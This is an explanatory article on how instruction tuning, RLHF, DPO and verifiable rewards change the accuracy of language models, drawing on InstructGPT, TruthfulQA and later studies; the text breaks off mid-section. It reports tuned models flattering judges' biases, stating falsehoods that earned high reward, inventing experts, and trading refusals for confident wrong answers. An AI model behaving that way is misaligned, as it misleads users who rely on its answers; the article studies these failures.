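# Instruction tuning, human feedback and the accuracy of language models

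## How a text predictor is trained to answer people

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Assistants such as ChatGPT begin as these predictors. Their developers then train them on examples of good answers and on judgments about which of two answers is better, which turns a program that continues text into one that responds to people. This training can also make the program more or less accurate, depending on who judges the answers and what they can check.

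Developers call the long first phase, in which the model only learns to predict text, pre-training. It produces a base model, and all later training is called post-training. Later work builds on the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned the base model GPT-3 into a set of models named InstructGPT. The researchers began with instruction tuning, which is supervised training on instructions paired with example answers. They then asked people to compare answers and used the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that scores how much people would like an answer. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers with high scores. The steps involving comparisons and scores are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

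### What a base model does with a question

In pre-training, a network is trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in web pages, scientific papers and code. At each position it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts it to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Nothing in the procedure marks a question as a request for an answer. The question "What is the second-highest mountain in Africa?" could plausibly be followed by the answer, Mount Kenya, or by another question, such as "What is the longest river in Asia?", because quiz questions often appear in lists.

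A base model may continue a prompt with more text instead of just answering it. When Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a short program and asked what one of its variables was for, it continued with four multiple-choice options, though it does answer that question about half the time. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly continues with George W. Bush, but then goes on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Placing a few sample questions and answers before the real question prevents much of this, because an answer then becomes the most likely continuation. Any comparison of a base model with a tuned one therefore depends partly on whether the base model gets such examples.

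For accuracy, the more important consequence of prediction is that a good predictor of human text repeats a claim about as often as similar texts make it, even when the claim is false. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Much of post-training consists of selecting among things the base model can already produce.

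### Imitating example answers

Instruction tuning keeps the prediction task and changes the text. Each item consists of a prompt x and an example answer y, and the loss, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model trained on, describes it, is the ordinary next-token loss on these pairs:

L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model, and π(yₜ | …) is the probability it assigns to the t-th token of the example answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. Training averages this sum over all the pairs. A token assigned probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss and one assigned 0.9 adds 0.11, so the loss falls as the model puts more probability on the exact words of the examples.

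Nothing else enters the formula, so if the person who wrote the example believed that Africa's second-highest mountain is Mount Stanley, training raises the probability of "Stanley" just as it would have raised that of the correct answer, "Kenya". Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage and a team of about 40 contractors. Later pipelines use far more prompts and take many of the answers from other language models. In *Tülu 3*, for example, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the solutions to roughly 220,000 maths problems.

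Good example answers are expensive to write. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't have written either one, and this is the practical reason for the next stage.

### Scoring answers by comparison

Suppose the instruction-tuned model produces two answers to the question about Africa, and a contractor reads both and picks one. The first is "I think it is Mount Kenya, though I am not completely sure." The second is "The second-highest mountain in Africa is Mount Stanley, which rises to 5,109 metres on the border between Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo." The hedged answer is right. Mount Stanley is the third-highest, although the fluent answer gives its height and location correctly.

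To turn such choices into scores, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives every answer a number r(x, y), the reward, and sets the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, it is 50%. A difference of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 1 / 1.368, or 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to the reward of every answer to a question would not change these probabilities, so no particular reward means "correct".

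The reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-tuned model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number. Training minimises

−log σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

and A is the answer the judge chose. If the reward model currently scores the rejected answer one point higher, the loss on that pair is 1.31. Once it scores the chosen answer one point higher, the loss is 0.31. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs at once.

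A judge's mistake enters the training signal here, because the record of a comparison contains the prompt, the two answers and the choice, but not the correct answer. If the contractor doesn't know which African mountains are the highest and finds the fluent answer more convincing, the record lists Mount Stanley as the preferred answer, and fitting the reward model pushes its score above that of Mount Kenya. Because the reward model fits thousands of comparisons together, isolated mistakes partly cancel out, but a bias that most judges share does not. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call a systematic tilt in the learned reward "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution".

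The way people judged InstructGPT left room for both kinds of error. Two contractors agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and to save money only one person judged most of them, so another contractor would have chosen differently in roughly one case in four. During training, the contractors put helpfulness to the user first. The researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. However, the researchers generally told contractors to skip items that required expertise they lacked.

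The leaning does not always favour confidence, either. Contractors had instructions to reward "epistemic humility", meaning openness about uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this explains the finished model's odd habit of hedging. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that no one can accurately predict it. Under those instructions, contractors might well have preferred the hedged answer about Mount Kenya.

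### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning now adjusts the language model so that its own answers earn high rewards. The objective is to

maximise E r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E is the average over prompts x and the answers y that the model π generates. π₀ is the starting model, normally the instruction-tuned one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over the generated answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and large when π often generates answers that π₀ would hardly ever give. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from π₀.

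The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (for InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring answers a little more likely. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for this stage have no human labels. The reward model replaces the human judges and scores answers that none of them has seen, which is the main reason for the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also stops the model from converging on a single high-scoring reply.

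The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) merely makes the probabilities sum to one. The ideal tuned model is the starting model with each answer reweighted by its reward. Take the two answers about Africa and ignore all others. Let the starting model give the hedged answer 60% of the time and the fluent one 40%, and let 73% of judges prefer the fluent one, so that its reward is one point higher. With β = 1, the fluent wrong answer rises from 40% to 64%. With β = 0.5 it reaches 83%, and with β = 0.2 it reaches 99%. A preference that about three judges in four share becomes something the model does almost every time.

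Actual training only approximates this solution, but it moves the model in the same direction. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation can amplify a bias in the reward but cannot create one; the bias comes from what the reward model learned from the comparisons. The same arithmetic can favour the correct answer just as strongly. If 73% of judges had picked Mount Kenya, training with β = 0.2 would have raised the probability of that correct answer from 60% to more than 99%.

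### Other ways to supply the signal

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can solve the equation above for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The awkward term Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears from the Bradley–Terry difference. Writing h(y) for β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), the loss becomes

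−log σ(h(A) − h(B))

and ordinary supervised training can minimise it on a fixed file of comparisons, without generating any new answers. The saving is large. In a trial by Lambert and colleagues, PPO took about 28 hours on two computing nodes and DPO about 4 hours on one, with slightly better average scores for DPO. A judge's mistake has a shorter path here, since the label acts on the language model directly.

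AI feedback replaces the human judge with a language model. For Tülu 3, a set of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert and colleagues collected four answers to each prompt and had GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-scoring answer became the rejected one. Truthfulness makes up only a quarter of the score, so an extra point for helpfulness offsets a point lost for truthfulness, and the truthfulness rating can reflect only the errors GPT-4o is able to detect.

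Verifiable rewards remove the need for preference judgements where answers can be checked automatically. The method keeps the reinforcement-learning objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function v(x, y), which in Tülu 3 returned 10 if the answer passed and 0 otherwise. For maths problems, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs", another program tests the constraint. If the reference answer were "Mount Kenya", such a check would pass the hedged reply and fail the fluent one, regardless of which a contractor preferred. A wrong reference answer or a sloppy check can still introduce mistakes, and a test for three paragraphs does not check whether their content is true.

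### A documented pipeline

Most companies keep their post-training data private, so open projects show most clearly how post-training is done. Tülu 3 set a pattern of instruction tuning, DPO and verifiable rewards. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) applied this pattern to a later family of models from the same institute, including Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

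| Stage | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 939,344 prompts | about 2.3 million prompts |
| Preference training (DPO) | 271,409 pairs for the smallest model; GPT-4o ratings decide | 200,000 pairs; a strong model's answer always beats a weak model's |
| Reinforcement learning | about 30,000 prompts; automatic checks only | about 105,000 prompts; automatic checks, plus a language-model judge for chat |

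The preference stage of Olmo 3 Think labels answers by which model wrote them, without a judge to compare them. For every prompt, the chosen answer comes from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. Training on this contrast worked better than training on the good answers alone. When Ettinger and colleagues continued instruction tuning a development model on the larger model's answers, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, but when they used the same answers as the preferred ones in DPO pairs, it rose to 72.9. However, the label is right only when the larger model's answer is better. If Qwen 3 32B wrongly names Mount Stanley and the smaller model correctly names Mount Kenya, the pair trains the model to prefer the wrong answer.

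In the reinforcement-learning stage, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes each answer more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If three out of eight answers pass a check worth 1 point, the passing answers get +0.625 and the failing ones −0.375. Maths, code and precise instructions have automatic checks. For general chat, which makes up about a fifth of the prompts, a language model scores each answer between 0 and 1, sometimes with a reference answer for comparison. The reward for answering an open-ended factual question may therefore depend on a model's judgment of quality, even in a pipeline known for its verifiable rewards.

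Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the penalty for drift, as had become common, and report no harm. Lambert and colleagues had found that their model's average scores typically fell as it moved further from its starting point. The mixture of tasks may explain part of the difference. When the Olmo team trained on precise instructions alone, scores for general chat dropped, and mixing in other kinds of prompts prevented this. The mixture also has limits. A much longer run of the same training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on a test of following precise instructions from 47.6 to 68.1, but its chat score fell from 74.2 to 69.1 and its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, stayed near 31.

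By late 2026 the order of the stages had become less fixed. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the familiar sequence followed by a round of distillation, in which a model learns to match the outputs of other models. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports starting the post-training of its largest model with reinforcement learning. The team trained five specialist copies, including one for following instructions and for abstention (declining to answer), and merged their weights into a single model. It used example answers last, to fill the remaining gaps.

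The K2 Team also put instruction-following data and records of models carrying out tasks into the later part of text-prediction training, and the Olmo team did something similar. A "base model" from 2026 may therefore already have been trained on many questions followed by answers, whereas GPT-3's training data included them only where they happened to appear on the web. Tests that compare such a model before and after tuning measure a smaller change.

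### Truthfulness, honesty, calibration and apparent accuracy

People use "accurate" for several different properties, which the two answers about Africa help distinguish. One is truthfulness, which is how far a model's statements match the facts. The hedged answer is truthful, but the fluent one is not, even though its details about Mount Stanley are correct. The fluent answer is a hallucination, a plausible statement that is false or that the given source does not support.

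Honesty is how far a model's statements match what the model represents as true. If the network's internal state encodes Mount Kenya as the answer, but it outputs the sentence about Mount Stanley because similar sentences earned high rewards, the statement is false and dishonest. The same sentence would be false but honest if pre-training had left the network with Mount Stanley as its best answer. The output alone can't distinguish these cases, so Ouyang and colleagues didn't measure honesty. Doing so would have required comparing the output with the model's "belief", which they had no way to read. They instead measured truthfulness by testing models on questions that invite common misconceptions and by counting invented details in tasks such as summarising a supplied text.

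Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and it can only be measured over many answers. A model is well calibrated at 70% confidence if about 70% of the answers it gives with that confidence, whether expressed in words or as a computed probability, are correct. "I think it is Mount Kenya, though I am not completely sure" suits a model that gets a fair share of such questions wrong. If the model always got them right, the same wording would be underconfident, as InstructGPT was about the pumpkin. A model that words every answer as firmly as the sentence about Mount Stanley, but is right only 70% of the time, is overconfident.

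Apparent accuracy is how often a judge with limited time and knowledge takes an answer to be correct. If seven out of ten contractors accept a fluent but false answer, its apparent accuracy is 70%. A reward model fitted to those contractors' choices can learn what they accept and like, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce more answers of that kind. How truthful those answers are depends on how often the contractors can tell a true answer from a false one.

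## Truthfulness tests before and after tuning

The most direct way to measure how post-training affects accuracy is to ask a model the same questions before and after it. These comparisons are the main evidence that tuning helps, and in most of them the tuned model gives more true answers. The size of the gain depends heavily on the test, the base model's prompt and who marks the answers. One study of 32 models also found that wrong answers became more common along with right ones.

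### Questions that invite a false answer

Many of these comparisons use *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions cover 38 categories, such as health, law and politics. One question is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. It can't, but the claim has circulated widely, so a base model may well answer yes.

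People answered 94% of the questions truthfully, while the best model in the original trial answered 58% truthfully. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models do better on most other language tasks. Lin and colleagues pointed out that training models to imitate human text would produce this result, because a larger model predicts that text more closely, including its misconceptions. They suggested that training models to do something other than imitate web text would improve truthfulness more than making them larger.

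The test scores each answer separately for truthfulness and informativeness. "I have no comment" is truthful but uninformative, so a model could reach 100% truthfulness by declining every question. Since tuning changes how readily a model answers, the share of answers that are both truthful and informative is usually a more useful measure than the truthfulness score alone.

TruthfulQA is also harder for GPT-3 than for other models, because its creators selected some questions adversarially, keeping ones that GPT-3 tended to get wrong. Another model that was no more accurate overall, but made different mistakes, would score higher on those questions. When Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 on the questions not selected this way, InstructGPT's gain shrank by only a couple of percentage points.

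### InstructGPT against GPT-3

InstructGPT was the first large test of whether human feedback makes a general-purpose model more truthful. Its training data included 13,000 prompts with example answers and another 33,000 prompts for which about 40 contractors ranked answers. OpenAI built versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). It tested them mainly on prompts from customers who had not contributed to the training data.

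Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3. The 85% fell to 71% when GPT-3 was given a prefix of sample tasks and answers, which two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for. A better prompt, without any training, therefore removed 14 points of InstructGPT's 35-point lead over an even split. New contractors who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences, so the model had not just learned the original contractors' tastes. But these figures don't measure truthfulness, because people can prefer answers that are false.

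Closed-domain tasks give better evidence about accuracy. In these tasks, such as summarising an article, everything in the answer should come from a supplied text, so contractors could check each answer against the text for made-up information. Ouyang and colleagues report that they found it in 41% of GPT-3's answers and 21% of InstructGPT's.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the announcement of the models in January 2022, also has figures for the supervised model, which had learned from example answers but had no reinforcement learning. They combine all three sizes:

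| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain answers with invented content | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Answers suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

The announcement gives 17.2% for InstructGPT and the paper gives 21%, but both figures are more than twice the supervised model's 7.8%. On this measure, all of the improvement came from imitating example answers, and reinforcement learning reversed part of it. On TruthfulQA, the supervised model did no better than GPT-3, and the gain appeared only after reinforcement learning. The claim that human feedback made the model more truthful therefore holds for TruthfulQA, but it holds for the other test only if InstructGPT is compared with GPT-3 rather than with the supervised model.

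The supervised model may have invented so little because it wrote less. The contractors' example answers to their own prompts had a median length of 18 tokens, and a short answer leaves little room for invention. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the same model's low toxicity scores could similarly reflect "very short or degenerate responses". The contractors' change of priorities, from helpfulness in training to truthfulness in the final evaluation, may also have mattered. They might prefer a summary with a plausible extra detail during training but reject it in the final evaluation. The published figures don't show which explanation is right.

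The TruthfulQA gain also needs correcting, because human ratings support a modest improvement. The introduction of the InstructGPT paper says that InstructGPT gives truthful and informative answers "about twice as often" as GPT-3, which fits the rise from 22.4% to 41.3%. In the results section, which relies on human ratings, Ouyang and colleagues call the improvement "small but significant" and note that the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. They also report automatic scores from models trained to mark TruthfulQA answers, which rose from 25.1% to 68.9% for the largest model. In the acknowledgements, they thank Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of TruthfulQA's creators, for pointing out that the automatic marking overstated the gains. Trained marking models, like other judges, can mistake a convincing answer for a true one, so the human ratings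 deserve more weight.

The automatic scores call for caution, but they help explain where the gain came from. These figures are for prompts that began with six sample questions and answers. The largest supervised model answered truthfully 51.5% of the time, against 28.4% for GPT-3, but only 27.1% of its answers were both truthful and informative, against 25.1% for GPT-3. Nearly all of its additional truthful answers were therefore uninformative. The largest InstructGPT answered truthfully 71.2% of the time, and almost all of those answers were also informative.

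Tuning also reversed the effect of size on truthfulness. Among the GPT-3 models, the smallest was the most truthful, at 31.2%. InstructGPT scored 29.7%, 47.6% and 71.2% as its size increased. This is probably because large base models have learned both misconceptions and their corrections, and tuning makes them produce the corrections more often. Small models may have learned fewer of the corrections.

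### Losses on other tests

InstructGPT improved on TruthfulQA but scored lower on some other tests. In one of these, SQuADv2, the model answers questions about a paragraph and should reply "Not in background" when the paragraph lacks the answer. Without sample answers in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 64.3 out of 100, and 43.7 after reinforcement learning. On DROP, which requires simple reasoning about a passage, such as finding the second-largest age group in a town, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1. Both scores measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer, so some of the drop may be a change of style, because a model that replies in full sentences can lose points without being wrong.

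To limit these losses, the researchers mixed ordinary text prediction on GPT-3's original training data into the reinforcement learning. The objective from the previous section gained a term:

γ · E log π(x)

where x is now a piece of the original training text and γ, which they set at 27.8, controls its weight. This brought SQuADv2 back to 59.9 but DROP only to 15.2. The mixed version is the one OpenAI called InstructGPT.

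The remedy of mixing in original training data seems to have made the models less truthful. With the mixing, the automatic TruthfulQA scores for truthful answers were 29.7% rather than 54.6% for the smallest model, 47.6% rather than 58.6% for the middle one, and 71.2% rather than 75.5% for the largest. The drop was greatest for the smallest model, which human raters also found slightly worse than GPT-3. Further training to predict web text presumably reinforces the errors in it. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the mixing may make undesirable behaviour more likely on some tasks if the original data contains it.

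Neither TruthfulQA nor the closed-domain tasks capture another kind of failure, which Ouyang and colleagues provoked by asking why it is important to eat socks after meditating. GPT-3 produced a mock dialogue about tasting enlightenment. InstructGPT's answer cited nonexistent experts who believe that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, added further theories, and ended with a note that no hard scientific evidence supports any of them. Few readers would take GPT-3's text for an answer, but InstructGPT's reads like a balanced one, partly because of the caveat. The researchers suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises. For the final evaluation, however, they explicitly told contractors that a good answer to "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" refutes the premise.

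### Later models on the same test

GPT-4 showed the same pattern on TruthfulQA. According to OpenAI's 2023 technical report, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF, although post-training worsened the model's calibration. As with InstructGPT, OpenAI tested its own model.

Tuned models now start from a higher level. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) gave all 817 questions to two small open models and had a larger one, Llama-3.3-70B, mark the answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was both truthful and informative on 61.1% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 76.1%. These figures are not directly comparable with the best model's 58% in 2021, which counts truthful answers whether or not they were informative and was marked differently.

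Truthfulness scores depend heavily on which model marks the answers. When Sun had other models mark the stored Llama answers again, Qwen-235B passed 50.6% of them and GPT-6 Astra passed 39.4%, almost 22 points below the original judge's score. Even the direction of an effect can depend on the judge. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answers raised the score by 3.1 points with the original judge and lowered it by 3.9 points with GPT-6 Astra. The two judges disagreed mainly about whether answers were true, especially when revisions had made them longer. Comparisons of a model before and after tuning have the same weakness, because tuned models usually write differently from their base models.

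A high TruthfulQA score does not imply good factual recall. In Sun's records, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is 15 points ahead of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA but 13 points behind on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge (62.8% against 75.6%). Avoiding popular errors and recalling facts are separate abilities, and tuning might improve one without the other.

The questions have also been public since 2021, so some may have entered later models' training data. When Sun trained a small add-on to a model on data that included 27% of the test questions, the model's score rose by 7.5 points. A version trained on other data scored 2 points below the unmodified model. The two runs differed in other ways, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the overlap, but a public test is weaker evidence about a model from 2026 than it was about InstructGPT.

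### More right answers and more wrong ones

Most accuracy tests count an answer as right or not right, so a refusal counts the same as a confident error. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) instead sorted answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, where avoidant covers refusals, admissions of ignorance and output that isn't an answer. They tested 32 models, ten from OpenAI's GPT series, ten from Meta's LLaMA series and twelve from BLOOM, an open project of the BigScience research community. Some were base models, and others had received instruction tuning, human feedback or both.

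The tasks were adding numbers of up to 100 digits, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions from elementary to graduate level, and doing practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. Each question came in 15 wordings that resembled ordinary requests. The models gave about 4.2 million answers, which the researchers scored with simple automatic rules.

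Larger and tuned models gave more correct answers in all three families. They also avoided far fewer questions, and GPT-4 avoided almost none. Plausible wrong answers replaced much of the avoidance, so the percentage of incorrect answers rose too. The shift was weaker in the LLaMA family but still clear.

A count with invented numbers shows how a model can become more accurate while a growing share of its failures are wrong answers. Suppose a base model and two possible tuned versions of it each get 100 questions:

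| | Base model | Tuned version A | Tuned version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30 | 55 | 80 |
| Avoidant | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Wrong answers as a share of failures | 20 of 70 = 29% | 40 of 45 = 89% | 15 of 20 = 75% |
| Correct answers as a share of attempts | 30 of 50 = 60% | 55 of 95 = 58% | 80 of 95 = 84% |

Accuracy rises in both versions, and so does the share of failures that are wrong answers rather than declined questions. This share doesn't measure how often the model fails. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong, and never declined, would score 100%, the worst possible result. Version B scores worse than the base model on this measure even though it makes fewer errors. Version A makes more errors than the base model, and since its attempts are no more reliable than before, its higher accuracy comes entirely from attempting more questions.

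Zhou and colleagues report that wrong answers made up a larger share of failures in tuned models and a much larger share of all answers, so the real models resemble version A more than version B in this respect. Whether version A is better than the base model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer scores 1, an avoided question 0 and a wrong answer −c, the base model scores 30 − 20c and version A scores 55 − 40c, so version A is better when c is below 1.25. For a quiz, c is probably below 1.25, but for a question about drug doses it is probably higher.

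Much of the base models' avoidance was output that no one could read as an answer, so it was not a sign of caution. Tuning removed this kind of output, and the avoidance that remained was more often an admission of not knowing. Zhou and colleagues count this as progress, though not consistent progress. Still, an obviously useless reply, whatever its cause, is less dangerous to someone relying on the output than a convincing error.

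These models made more errors as questions got harder. A careful model would also have declined more often, but with few and weak exceptions these did not. They were unreliable on easy questions too. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, and no LLaMA model got 60% right even at the easiest level, after an allowance for guessing on the science questions. Users therefore can't assume that a model that solves hard problems will handle simple ones.

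People checking the answers did not make up for this. Zhou and colleagues asked online participants to judge whether model outputs were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to answer "unsure". Participants often accepted wrong answers as correct. Such mistakes were rare enough for people to rely on their own checking only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to verify. Participants could recognise hard questions but were not suspicious enough of the answers to them. Most had no special expertise, and a chemist would presumably catch more errors in chemistry. The results also compare checking across levels of difficulty, so they show that people miss errors, but not that a tuned model's errors are harder to spot than a base model's.

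The newest models in the study date from 2023, and none used external tools or long written reasoning as assistants do in 2026. The study's percentages are therefore a poor guide to the error rates of current products, but the distinction between avoiding a question and getting it wrong still applies.

### Separating the causes

GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 in size and training data as well as tuning. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared three LLaMA-2 models with their chat versions, and six BLOOM models with their tuned versions, called BLOOMz, since each pair shares the same pre-training. Across these families, the tuned models avoided questions much less often and gave wrong answers much more often, which makes tuning a likely cause. It is not the only one, because larger untuned models also gave a higher proportion of wrong answers than smaller ones.

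The pairs can't show which part of tuning is responsible. The LLaMA-2 chat models had gone through instruction tuning, RLHF and several kinds of safety training before testing. BLOOMz is more informative because it had only instruction tuning on a collection of tasks, with no human comparisons or reward model. The BLOOM family showed the same general pattern, so human judges' preference for confident answers cannot be the whole explanation. Training on examples that nearly always contain an answer might be enough to make a model answer almost every question.

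The effect of training on TruthfulQA scores is hard to separate from the effect of the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues tested the 175-billion-parameter versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT with three prompts. In the automatic scores, the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose from 25.1% for GPT-3 to 68.9% for InstructGPT when the prompt contained sample questions and answers. It rose from 22.6% to 49.4% when the prompt contained only an instruction to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, and from 24.2% to 31.5% when it contained both the instruction and the samples. The gain thus ranges from 44 points down to 7, partly because InstructGPT follows the instruction to hold back, which makes it less informative. Changing the prompt alone also doubled GPT-3's share of truthful answers, informative or not, from 28.4% with the samples to 57.0% with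 the instruction.

A higher score could also mean either that a model has learned new facts or that it has become more likely to state facts it already had. OpenAI favoured the idea that tuning "unlocks" existing abilities, because InstructGPT's tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pre-training. For the largest model, the supervised and reinforcement-learning runs took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, against 3,640 for pre-training. The model is unlikely to have learned new facts on a large scale from so little training, but an example answer containing a fact the base model doesn't know could still teach it that fact, or teach it to answer confidently without knowing. Comparing the test scores of two finished models can't separate these effects, because the training data varied in too many ways at once.

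## Experiments on learning from example answers

Researchers have chosen the example answers themselves in experiments that test whether instruction tuning teaches a model new facts, makes the facts it already has easier to retrieve, or only changes its style. They vary the number of examples, who wrote them, their tone, and whether the model already had the facts in them. On the whole, models pick up a new style from very few examples but learn new facts slowly. The examples also affect how well models use the facts they already had, and can make them worse at it.

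### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* the "superficial alignment hypothesis", that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training. Later training teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model has already processed many styles of text, such as encyclopaedias, forum arguments and quiz sheets, and tuning would only select the style of a helpful assistant. If this is right, a small number of examples should be enough.

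"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports an experiment with LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta. The researchers tuned it on 1,000 prompts with good answers. They took 750 of these from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, and wrote 200 themselves. They used no comparisons between answers and no reward model. Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, Google Bard's 58% of the time, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples from another collection.

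Training on a thousand carefully prepared examples can therefore produce an assistant whose answers people like, but those preferences provide little evidence for or against the hypothesis's claim about knowledge.

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) instead used tests with known answers. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on a thousand worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the maths copy 46.5%. GPT-4o then compared the two copies' answers, following the judging instructions from the LIMA study. It chose the LIMA copy's answers in 84.4% of cases and the maths copy's in 0.24%, apparently because of the LIMA copy's chatty style. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-4o more often chose the more accurate model, so style doesn't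 always determine its choice.

Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by type and found that formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500. They took this as evidence against the hypothesis, because tuning kept improving an ability that the hypothesis said it would only reveal.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the hypothesis never required a few examples to bring a model to its peak. They restate it in terms of the shortest computer program that makes a model good at a task:

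C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, is at least δ }

Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P the program. The program's length includes any examples, prompt or extra weights it contains. A short program means the model already contained most of what the task requires.

By this measure, much of the ability is there before tuning. The pre-trained models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K on their own. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Gaining the last few points can take a much longer program. Before post-training, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, needed a program of several gigabytes to reach its best score, but after post-training, making the program longer than about a kilobyte improved the score little.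 Post-training seems to make abilities easier to reach, although the post-training data included GSM8K's practice problems, which would also shorten the program needed.

The two studies differ more in how they define "superficial" than in their results. Both also rely heavily on maths, which may be a poor guide to factual recall because a model can work out the answer to a sum it has never seen, but not a fact such as where a village is.

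### Copying a stronger model

In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the copies were nearly as good as the original. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested copies of their own more thoroughly. They tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the copies with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated roughly 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

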